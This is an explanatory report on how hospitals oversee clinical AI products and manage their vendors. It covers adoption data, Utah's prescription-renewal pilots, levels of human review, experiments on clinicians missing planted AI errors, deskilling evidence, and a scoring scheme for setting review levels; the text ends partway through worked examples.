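# Human oversight and vendor management of clinical AI

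## What clinical AI products do and how hospitals manage medical vendors

Clinical AI products are software that uses machine learning to inform, draft or make decisions about a patient's care. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients are getting worse, read scans, and write notes and messages. In a few pilots, software also renews prescriptions. Hospitals usually buy these products from outside vendors and are responsible for both human oversight and vendor management. Human oversight means deciding which outputs a person checks, when, and with what power to stop them. Vendor management means choosing the product, testing it, writing the contract, monitoring its performance and, if necessary, getting rid of it.

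Most American hospitals now use both predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from a patient's data, and generative AI, which produces new text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed survey responses from 2,203 acute care hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. After weighting to represent the whole country, 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 69% used predictive AI, and 77% used generative AI. Hospitals that used any AI reported about nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey. A hospital could report using a note-writing tool whether one clinic was trying it or every doctor relied on it, so these figures show how many hospitals use AI but not how much of their care involves it.

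Growth is harder to interpret than the headline figure suggests. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put the 2024 share at 31.5%, but counted only generative tools built into the electronic health record, the hospital's main patient database. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still nearly double. For predictive AI built into the record, the reported share fell from 71% of hospitals in 2024, according to the federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC, to 57% in the 2025 data. Changes in the questions or in who answered probably explain more of that drop than hospitals switching models off.

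In 2024, 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported from the same federal data. The gap persisted in 2025, though it was narrower for generative tools.

### Four kinds of product

Risk-scoring software calculates a number from data already in the patient's record and raises an alert when the number passes a cut-off. The standard example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The software monitors vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive and warns a nurse when a patient may be developing it. Seventy percent of hospitals use AI to predict such risks for inpatients.

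AI image readers look for signs of disease in scans or photographs. One type examines pictures of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends that a physician review its findings alongside the patient's own account and an examination to rule out false positives. About 55% of hospitals use AI to help interpret images.

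Drafting tools write text for a clinician to correct and sign. One of these, the ambient scribe, records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a structured visit note; 73% of hospitals have one, more than any other clinical AI product. Other tools draft replies to messages patients send through a hospital's online portal (42% of hospitals) or write discharge summaries (34%).

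An agent carries out a task itself. The survey list had no entry for agents that prescribe, and the best documented example comes from outside hospitals. In Utah, Doctronic runs an agent that handles requests to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or touch controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's public page on the pilot. Existing law does not let software renew prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it did not plan to step in, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A second Utah pilot, from Nolla Health, issues first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

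### One prescription request, three arrangements

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software handles a patient's request to renew a medicine she has taken for years. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside checking service and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to her identity and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If a newer prescription shows a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the software asks why she takes the medicine, whether it works, what side effects she has had, what else she takes, and whether her health, allergies or laboratory tests have changed. It then approves the renewal or passes the request to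 a physician.

With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each AI output before it takes effect. In the pilot, a physician licensed in Utah reads the patient's answers and the proposed renewal, and must approve the renewal before anything is sent to the pharmacy. The draft agreement requires this for the first 250 patients. The pilot was still at this stage about three months after launch. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article from October, described the same arrangement.

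With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts, and a person watches and intervenes in flagged or sampled cases. The AI sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy unless the request triggers a warning, in which case it waits for a physician. A reviewer sees the other requests only afterward, if at all. Under the draft agreement, physicians review every decision for Doctronic's next 1,000 patients after the AI makes it. If a physician then finds a missed drug interaction, they can phone the patient, but the patient may already have been taking the tablets for days.

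With a *human over the loop*, people set the rules and limits and review overall results rather than single cases. They choose which medicines the agent may renew and how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. Each month they review the total numbers of approved requests, refused requests, complaints and reported harms. If something looks wrong, they change the rules for everyone. Utah has used this kind of control. After its medical licensing board objected to the Doctronic pilot, the state kept the program but took two drugs off the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

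A single product can have more than one oversight arrangement. Utah's rules about permitted drugs apply while physicians still approve every renewal. Nolla Health's acne pilot never moves entirely to over-the-loop oversight, because physicians must read at least 10% of cases even in its last phase (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

Other writers use the labels more loosely. The European Commission's expert group defined human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Read literally, this definition covers a system that a person could stop, even if nobody ever does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count people who label data as humans in the loop.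 Kandikatla and Radeljić prefer "human in command" for the highest level of authority, which is close to over the loop, but in their example a researcher approves or rejects an AI system's recommendations in a clinical trial. When a vendor says "there's a human in the loop", a buyer should ask who that person is, whether they act before or after the patient is affected, and what they can stop.

All three arrangements depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with less checking than it needs, makes that less likely. For instance, a physician who has approved 200 sound renewals in a row may approve the next one without opening the list of the patient's other medicines.

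### What the accuracy figures mean

Vendors of risk scores and image readers usually quote sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the product flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. If 2% of 10,000 patients have the condition, a score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 160 patients and wrongly flag 980.

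| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The nurse answering the alerts needs a different number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%, so she sees about six false alarms for every real case. That is worse than "80% sensitivity, 90% specificity" sounds, because healthy patients so outnumber sick ones that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more alerts than correctly flagging 80% of the sick.

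The predictive value therefore depends on how common the condition is among the patients, even when the software stays the same. On a ward where 10% of patients have the condition, the same score gives 800 true alerts and 900 false ones per 10,000 patients, and its predictive value rises to 47%. On a ward where 0.5% have it, the predictive value drops to about 4%. A hospital can also change the cut-off. Lowering it catches some of the 40 missed patients but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

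Accuracy alone is a misleading measure. The score in the table classifies 8,980 patients correctly, or 90%. Software that never raised an alert would be correct for 98% of all the patients, yet it would miss every patient it was meant to find.

The same table works for a renewal agent if the "condition" is a request that should not be approved. The 40 missed patients then become 40 unsafe renewals that the agent approved. The table works badly for drafting tools because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, long-form text often has no single correct version to check against. A hospital therefore has to count particular faults, such as a wrong dose in a note or a symptom left out.

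### How a hospital manages a scanner supplier

Hospitals have bought complicated machines for decades, and the way they handle CT scanners shows what their purchasing and engineering departments can already do.

After a supplier installs a scanner, the hospital first runs an acceptance test. Its medical physicist scans a phantom, a test object of known size and density, and compares image sharpness, noise and radiation dose with the specification in the purchase contract. Hospitals often hold back part of the price until the machine passes.

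After that, the service contract covers the scanner. The supplier promises that the scanner will work for a stated share of the hours the hospital needs it (uptime). A promise of 98% on a machine that runs around the clock still allows about 175 hours of downtime a year, so the contract also has to define downtime, set how quickly an engineer must respond, and state the credit the hospital receives if the supplier falls short. Terms like these make up a service-level agreement (SLA). Engineers visit on a schedule to replace worn parts and recalibrate the scanner, and between visits hospital staff regularly scan a phantom and log the result.

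Manufacturers sometimes find a fault in a whole model line and send out a recall notice. The manufacturer lists the affected models or serial numbers and tells the hospital to stop using the machine, arrange a repair, or keep using it with a precaution. Hospital staff must then check the notice against the equipment inventory, find the machine and record the fix. Near the end of the service contract, the hospital reviews the downtime log, the repair bills and how many more years the manufacturer will supply parts. It then renews the contract, hires another service company or buys a new scanner.

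This works because a scanner changes little in the months after it passes a test, and because people tend to notice when it breaks.

### Where clinical AI departs from the routine

Clinical AI differs from scanners in four ways, and each makes some part of the routine hospitals use to manage scanners ineffective. The differences are partly of degree, since scanners also get software updates and a poor operator can get bad results from a good scanner.

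**Results depend on local patients.** A risk score can have a predictive value of 47% in one hospital and 14% in another, whereas a phantom gives much the same reading in any hospital. Differences in how hospitals record data can shift the score's results further. The vendor's test results are therefore no substitute for *local validation*, which means testing the product on the buyer's own patients and records before relying on it. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, had heard from people at major hospital systems that vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Even a fraction of that would strain a small community hospital's budget. The hospital also can't count on a regulator to have done the work, since Cohen says that federal regulators never review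 the vast majority of medical AI.

**A clinical AI product can change after a hospital tests it.** A vendor can replace the model behind a risk score overnight without visibly changing the screen that nurses see. The acceptance test results then apply to a product the hospital no longer uses. Hospitals make changes too. In the 2025 survey, about half of the hospitals using AI said they had developed some of it themselves, which Richwine and colleagues think mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by rewriting their instructions. New functions can also arrive in software the hospital already has. Among hospitals that use AI to draft portal messages, 77% get it solely from their health record vendor, so there may be no separate purchase to prompt a test. Performance can also decline without an update when patients or clinical practice change, which is usually called *drift*.

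**Errors are often silent.** A broken scanner stops or shows streaks across the image, but the score produced no alert for the 40 patients it missed. An invented detail in a visit note reads as smoothly as the true ones around it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make mistakes "at rates and in patterns that output review does not detect". Their position paper is about AI agents in general and does not measure clinical products, but the table shows the same problem. A hospital that studies only its alerts will never learn about the missed cases. To find them, it has to check patients who were not flagged. Uptime figures don't reveal these errors either, because software can run all year while producing wrong results.

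**The outcome depends on how staff use the AI.** Cohen says doctors can largely describe in advance how a statin's effects will vary, but the results of medical AI may differ between hospital systems according to their resources, their staffing and training, and the age and experience of the people using it. In the earlier example of 1,140 alerts, if nurses worn down by false alarms respond to only half of them, and pick no better than chance, the score leads to action for 80 of the 200 sick patients instead of 160. The vendor can truthfully report 80% sensitivity even though staff act on the alerts for only 40% of sick patients. A contract written like a scanner's does not cover that loss, which happens on the ward.

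## How often clinicians catch AI errors

When a clinician reviews what an AI product has produced, the review removes only the errors that the clinician notices and corrects. The share removed this way is the *catch rate*, and a hospital can use it to estimate how many errors get through:

errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

A more accurate AI tool may not reduce the number of errors that reach patients if reviewers become less careful as errors become rarer. Suppose a tool drafts 10,000 replies to patient messages and 2% of the drafts contain an error. If reviewers catch 60% of the 200 wrong drafts, 80 reach patients. Now suppose the vendor halves the error rate to 1%, but reviewers relax because they see fewer errors. If they catch only 20% of the 100 wrong drafts, 80 still reach patients.

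A vendor can estimate the error rate by testing the software alone. The catch rate depends on the reviewers, so measuring it requires knowing which outputs are wrong and observing how reviewers respond to them. This is hard to do in live care, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant the errors.

### Wrong drafts of patient messages

Biro and colleagues ran one of these experiments in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelled medicine name, outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,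 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the average physician missed two-thirds of the four wrong drafts. At that rate, 133 of the 200 wrong drafts in the example above would reach patients. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and one fixed all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts without editing them. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as proof of careful review will therefore overestimate how often its clinicians catch errors.

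Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool, and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts led them to check less, the same mechanism as in the 1% example above. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Diagnosing a patient requires physicians to think through the case, which should give them some protection against bad advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what large language models (the software behind ChatGPT) can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations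 on three of the cases for 22 physicians chosen at random.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a trial in which one group of physicians received sound AI advice and another received flawed advice. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

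The loss on the flawed cases alone was probably larger, because the averages seem to include the three cases with sound advice. NEJM Clinician reported that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. The trial did not compare trained with untrained physicians, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*. It shows that AI errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, but it can't show that the training was useless. Researchers have also tried nudges as a safeguard.

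Radiologists did worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
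|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is effectively the rate at which readers caught the AI's errors. Experience roughly doubled this rate, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms with incorrect AI suggestions.

Attempts to help clinicians catch AI errors by showing the reasons behind a suggestion have had discouraging results so far. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from following the biased advice.

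In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a tool that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions on their own, then saw the tool's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

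In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the tool was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 31 times (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Citations are meant to help readers check an answer, but here the ones that seemed relevant made physicians much more likely to accept a wrong one. These physicians had also already committed to an answer of their own, an advantage that someone opening a finished draft doesn't have.

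AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported judgments of whether the share of tumor cells was above or below 25%. They changed their judgment to match the AI's 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Wrong switches were no more common under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

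### AI notes, and why omissions are harder to see

*For the record*, a review of ambient scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences had content left out of the note. Of these errors, 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the inventions were spread evenly across notes, about a quarter of 40-sentence notes would contain a serious one. O'Kane and colleagues have low confidence in the evidence on accuracy, most of which comes from simulations and single sites.

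Review removes many of these errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite one study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These reviewers did far better than the physicians who checked patient messages, perhaps because a misheard word often looks odd on the page. But careful checking takes time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which would be an hour and a half for a clinic of 20 patients.

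*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul. They wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then did the same cases again by editing AI drafts. The median time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. All six had written up the same patient earlier, so conditions for noticing the error were close to ideal.

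Three other emergency physicians then rated the notes without knowing how each had been written. The edited notes scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for the handwritten ones. The unedited AI drafts scored 4.45 and were also rated more complete than the edited versions. The differences are small and the raters did not agree closely on correctness, but the results show that the formula does not account for the errors reviewers can add or the useful details they can delete.

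Six of the 50 drafts omitted something. Song and colleagues checked whether physicians had deleted the invented treatment but did not report how many restored the missing items. They found that physicians working without AI had left out the same item in 21 of 36 handwritten notes. So some of the omissions an auditor counts are details that many physicians don't consider worth recording.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A physician who remembers the visit may notice a false statement as she reads, but to find an omission she has to recall what the patient said or check the chart, work out what the note should contain, and notice what is missing. Nothing in a fluent draft prompts her to do this. In Biro's experiment, the reply about the sick child offered generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed that it ignored a medical emergency.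 Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real patient-portal conversations, in which AI-drafted replies frequently skipped the follow-up questions, though every sentence in such a reply may be true.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. The study was small and its test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, but a drop of that size suggests that hospitals should measure how often clinicians catch findings the AI missed separately from how often they catch its false findings.

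### What small experiments leave open

A hospital can't use any of these catch rates in the formula for its own product, because good products make errors much less often than the AI in these experiments. Errors made up 22% of the drafts in Biro's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's, and half of the cases in the flawed arm of Qazi's. Reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because they stop expecting them. But they might catch a larger share in practice than in an experiment, because they know their patients, can call them, and are accountable if something goes wrong. Vignette studies can't show which effect is stronger.

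The catch rate is uncertain even for the task in the experiment, because few physicians took part. Five of 20 (25%) caught the ketoacidosis error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%. At those rates, about 102 to 182 of every 200 similar errors would reach patients. Biro and colleagues also planted only four errors, which is a bigger weakness. None was a wrong dose, and the catch rate for wrong doses may differ greatly from the rate for misspelled medicine names.

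The experiments also stop when the physician presses "send" or names a diagnosis. After that, a pharmacist may query the misspelled medicine, or the child's mother may go to the emergency department anyway. An error that reaches a patient doesn't always cause harm, and these studies did not measure whether patients were harmed.

Findings from live care look less alarming, but they measure how clinicians use AI output rather than how often they catch its errors. At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in other live pilots, where clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they did use. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate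 primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for a specialist, the researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the AI's assessments into their notes and found none.

Discarded drafts are good evidence that busy clinicians don't accept everything the AI writes, but little evidence of how often they catch errors. Clinicians may discard drafts because they are too long or sound wrong, and an unused draft can't hurt anyone, whether or not it was correct. The important measure is how many of the errors in the drafts clinicians used remained in the messages they sent. To find that out, someone has to check the sent messages against the patients' records.

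### Whether reliance on AI erodes skill

Catch rates could also fall over time, because a clinician who has let software find abnormalities for a year may become worse at finding the ones it misses. The evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI draws a box on the video around possible polyps and doctors already track a standard measure of skill, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

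In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported a worrying fall in doctors' detection rate during colonoscopies done without AI after four Polish centers introduced it. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Sánchez treats this as only an early signal. The study was not randomized, and a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

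Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly from its starting level.

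The Norwegian results suggest that any fall in detection there was smaller than in Poland. In Poland, exposure to AI was associated with an odds ratio of 0.69 for finding an adenoma, where 1 means no change. In Norway, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for the others, both entirely above 0.69. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

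Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. AI could even improve trainees' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI, although they studied only six doctors.

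If reviewers lose skill only while the AI is in use, a hospital should not be very reassured that the skill returns afterward, because reviewers need it while the AI is running.

### Is the review symbolic?

Three publications in 2026 argued that regulators and hospitals rely too heavily on clinician review. Their arguments differ, and the experiments support some better than others.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist scanning a patient's thyroid. She sees a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and defend her decision, and she may be liable if the software turns out to be right. On this account, putting a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for the product's safety from its developer to a doctor who is already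 short of time and can't see how the software reached its answer.

Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, agrees that physicians are poorly prepared to catch AI errors and adds that some errors can't be detected at the bedside. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* gives his example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere. The algorithm had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease, and a doctor could not discover that from a single X-ray.

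Abulibdeh and colleagues make the strongest criticism, in a *Lancet* viewpoint from June that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarized for an international health forum. They call human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance" and argue that it misses unfairness in particular, because a reviewer who sees one patient at a time can't see a pattern across thousands. The best-known example, an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues that Sánchez describes, supports their argument. It examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting their health costs. Because less is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, the algorithm passed over many of them. In a simulation that ranked patients by illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Even a careful reviewer checking one case at a time would catch almost no errors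 of this kind.

The main reply to critics is that clinicians usually do better with AI than without it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and counted 121 with positive results. Of the 87 that directly compared people with and without AI, 76 were positive. They warn that these counts don't measure how well the collaboration works, since "positive" could mean a more accurate diagnosis, a faster one or a user who liked the tool. Few of the studies followed patients. Only 11 covered administrative work and documentation, although note-writing tools are the most common clinical AI product in American hospitals.

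The best single piece of evidence on this side is a Swedish trial of breast screening, summarized by Sánchez, that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which are the ones a careless reader would have missed, were no more common than under standard reading (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). This trial is stronger evidence about the overall safety of AI-supported screening than a laboratory study of 27 radiologists, because it was large and involved real patients.

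Trials of clinicians with and without AI show whether the product is worth having, but they don't refute critics who doubt that the review step adds much. To test that, researchers would have to compare reviewed AI with the same AI unreviewed. A product can raise average performance while its reviewers miss most of its errors, and the dermatology study shows both effects in the same 46 people.

In several randomized trials that also tested the AI alone, physicians using AI did not reliably outperform it. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later randomized trials in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI still did not reliably beat the AI alone. All three trials used prepared cases,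 which favor software because someone has already collected and written down the relevant facts.

Physicians in Goh's study would have scored higher by accepting more of the AI's answers, so excessive trust can't explain results like these. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* recounts the same finding by Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, which studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average they didn't benefit from it because they gave its output too little weight. Reviewers can therefore fail by accepting the AI's errors or by rejecting its good advice, and telling them to be more skeptical reduces the first failure but may increase the second.

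Neither Strong and colleagues nor the critics conclude that clinicians should simply be left out. Strong and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed did not treat a human in the loop as a sufficient safeguard on its own. They proposed training, clear ways to override the software, and records of when it influenced a decision. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems. Price would give clinicians a narrower, clearly defined role for now. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test how products perform with little clinician oversight, and experts to check random samples once the products are in use. Some products have already passed such a test. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, which Sánchez also describes, software screened for diabetic retinopathy with no specialist checking its readings and reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7%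 specificity.

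## Deciding how much human review each product needs

A hospital can have people review every AI output (in the loop), flagged and sampled outputs (on the loop), or only overall results (over the loop). Paying clinicians to check every output may still let most of the errors through, as the experiments with planted errors showed. But if nobody checks anything, the hospital will learn about errors when patients are injured.

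Kandikatla and Radeljić base the level of human review on risk. They want a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and on the loop for low-risk ones, such as software that processes reports of minor side effects in clinical trials and passes the unclear ones to staff. Risk is a sensible starting point, but a hospital also needs to know whether anyone else would notice an error and how well the product has worked on its own patients, and it needs enough staff to do the review it chooses.

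### Scoring a use

Staff should score each use of a product separately, because the same software can be fairly safe in one use and dangerous in another. They first write down what the software does, for which patients, and what happens if nobody steps in. Then they score the use from 1 to 3 on four factors.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a serious error | Extra work or annoyance | Treatable harm | Death or lasting injury |
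| Reversibility | Staff can undo it before it affects the patient | Staff can undo it later, at some cost to the patient | Nobody can undo it |
| Would someone notice later? | Yes, within about a day | Perhaps, at the next visit | Probably not |
| Local evidence | Good results on the hospital's own patients | A small local test, or good results elsewhere | The vendor's figures only |

A person reviews every output if the total is 9 to 12. Staff review flagged and sampled outputs at 7 or 8, and overall results at 4 to 6. The scale is a starting convention rather than a validated instrument, and a hospital can move the cut-offs. Whatever the total, a person should review every output if an error could kill someone and probably nobody would notice it, because staff can't reverse an error that nobody finds.

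Two people who would have to deal with the consequences, such as a ward nurse and a pharmacist, should score each use separately and then compare scores. If one gives "would someone notice?" a 1 and the other a 3, they probably disagree about what happens on the ward, which they can go and check.

The fifth factor is volume, which staff should convert into hours instead of adding it to the total:

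review hours per day = outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ 60

At a given error rate, more outputs mean more errors, which strengthens the case for human review, but they also leave less time to review each output. A single score for volume would not show both effects.

The total sets the closest level of review a use needs, and the looser levels still apply. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes similar levels, in which a radiologist corrects the AI's report for one patient, a system designer watches for drift across patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining after reading patients' reports. Hospitals need the looser levels to find errors that only show up across many patients, such as the cost-predicting algorithm's neglect of Black patients.

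A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) proposed that medical staff meet every week, fortnight or month to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. That could work for a sepsis score used on two wards. For note-drafting software, the review would cover nearly every visit, so staff would need to work from totals and a sample of cases.

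### Four products worked through

The scores below are illustrative. They assume the hospital has run a small local test of every product except the renewal agent, which is new.

| Use | Severity | Reversibility | Noticed later | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score that alerts ward nurses | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Visit-note drafter | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Chest X-ray reader that reorders the radiologist's queue | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
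| Chest X-ray reader that reports normal films on its own | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Renewal agent, any long-term medicine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Renewal agent, low-risk medicines, good local results | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

**Sepsis score.** At this total, a person should review every output, but reviewing every score is impossible. Software that rescores 400 inpatients each hour produces 9,600 scores a day, which would take 160 hours to review at one minute each. A nurse can review every alert instead, and is already involved at that point because an alert does nothing until someone acts on it.

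Nobody reviews the patients who trigger no alert, and in the earlier example 40 of those 8,860 patients had the condition. A random sample of 200 of them would contain about one missed case. Staff will find far more missed cases by starting with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and counting how many triggered no alert.

The score of 1 for "noticed later" also depends on nurses continuing their ordinary checks of temperature, pulse and blood pressure. If the hospital cut those checks because it had the software, that score would rise to 3 and the total to 11.

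**Visit-note drafter.** This use scores 9 mostly because nobody is likely to notice an invented or missing detail once the note is in the record. The clinician who saw the patient is the best person to catch such errors, so she should read every note before signing it. The patient was also at the visit, so letting patients read and correct their notes adds a second check for little extra work. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite work suggesting that patients who take part in the reasoning can prompt physicians to engage more critically with AI output, but they warn that this can't replace systematic oversight.

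**Chest X-ray reader.** An AI reader that only reorders the queue can delay a film, but a radiologist still reads it. Reviewing a sample of the AI's output is enough, along with a rule that no film waits longer than a set number of hours. For products that interpret images, radiologists usually review and edit the AI's output before it enters the official record, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*.

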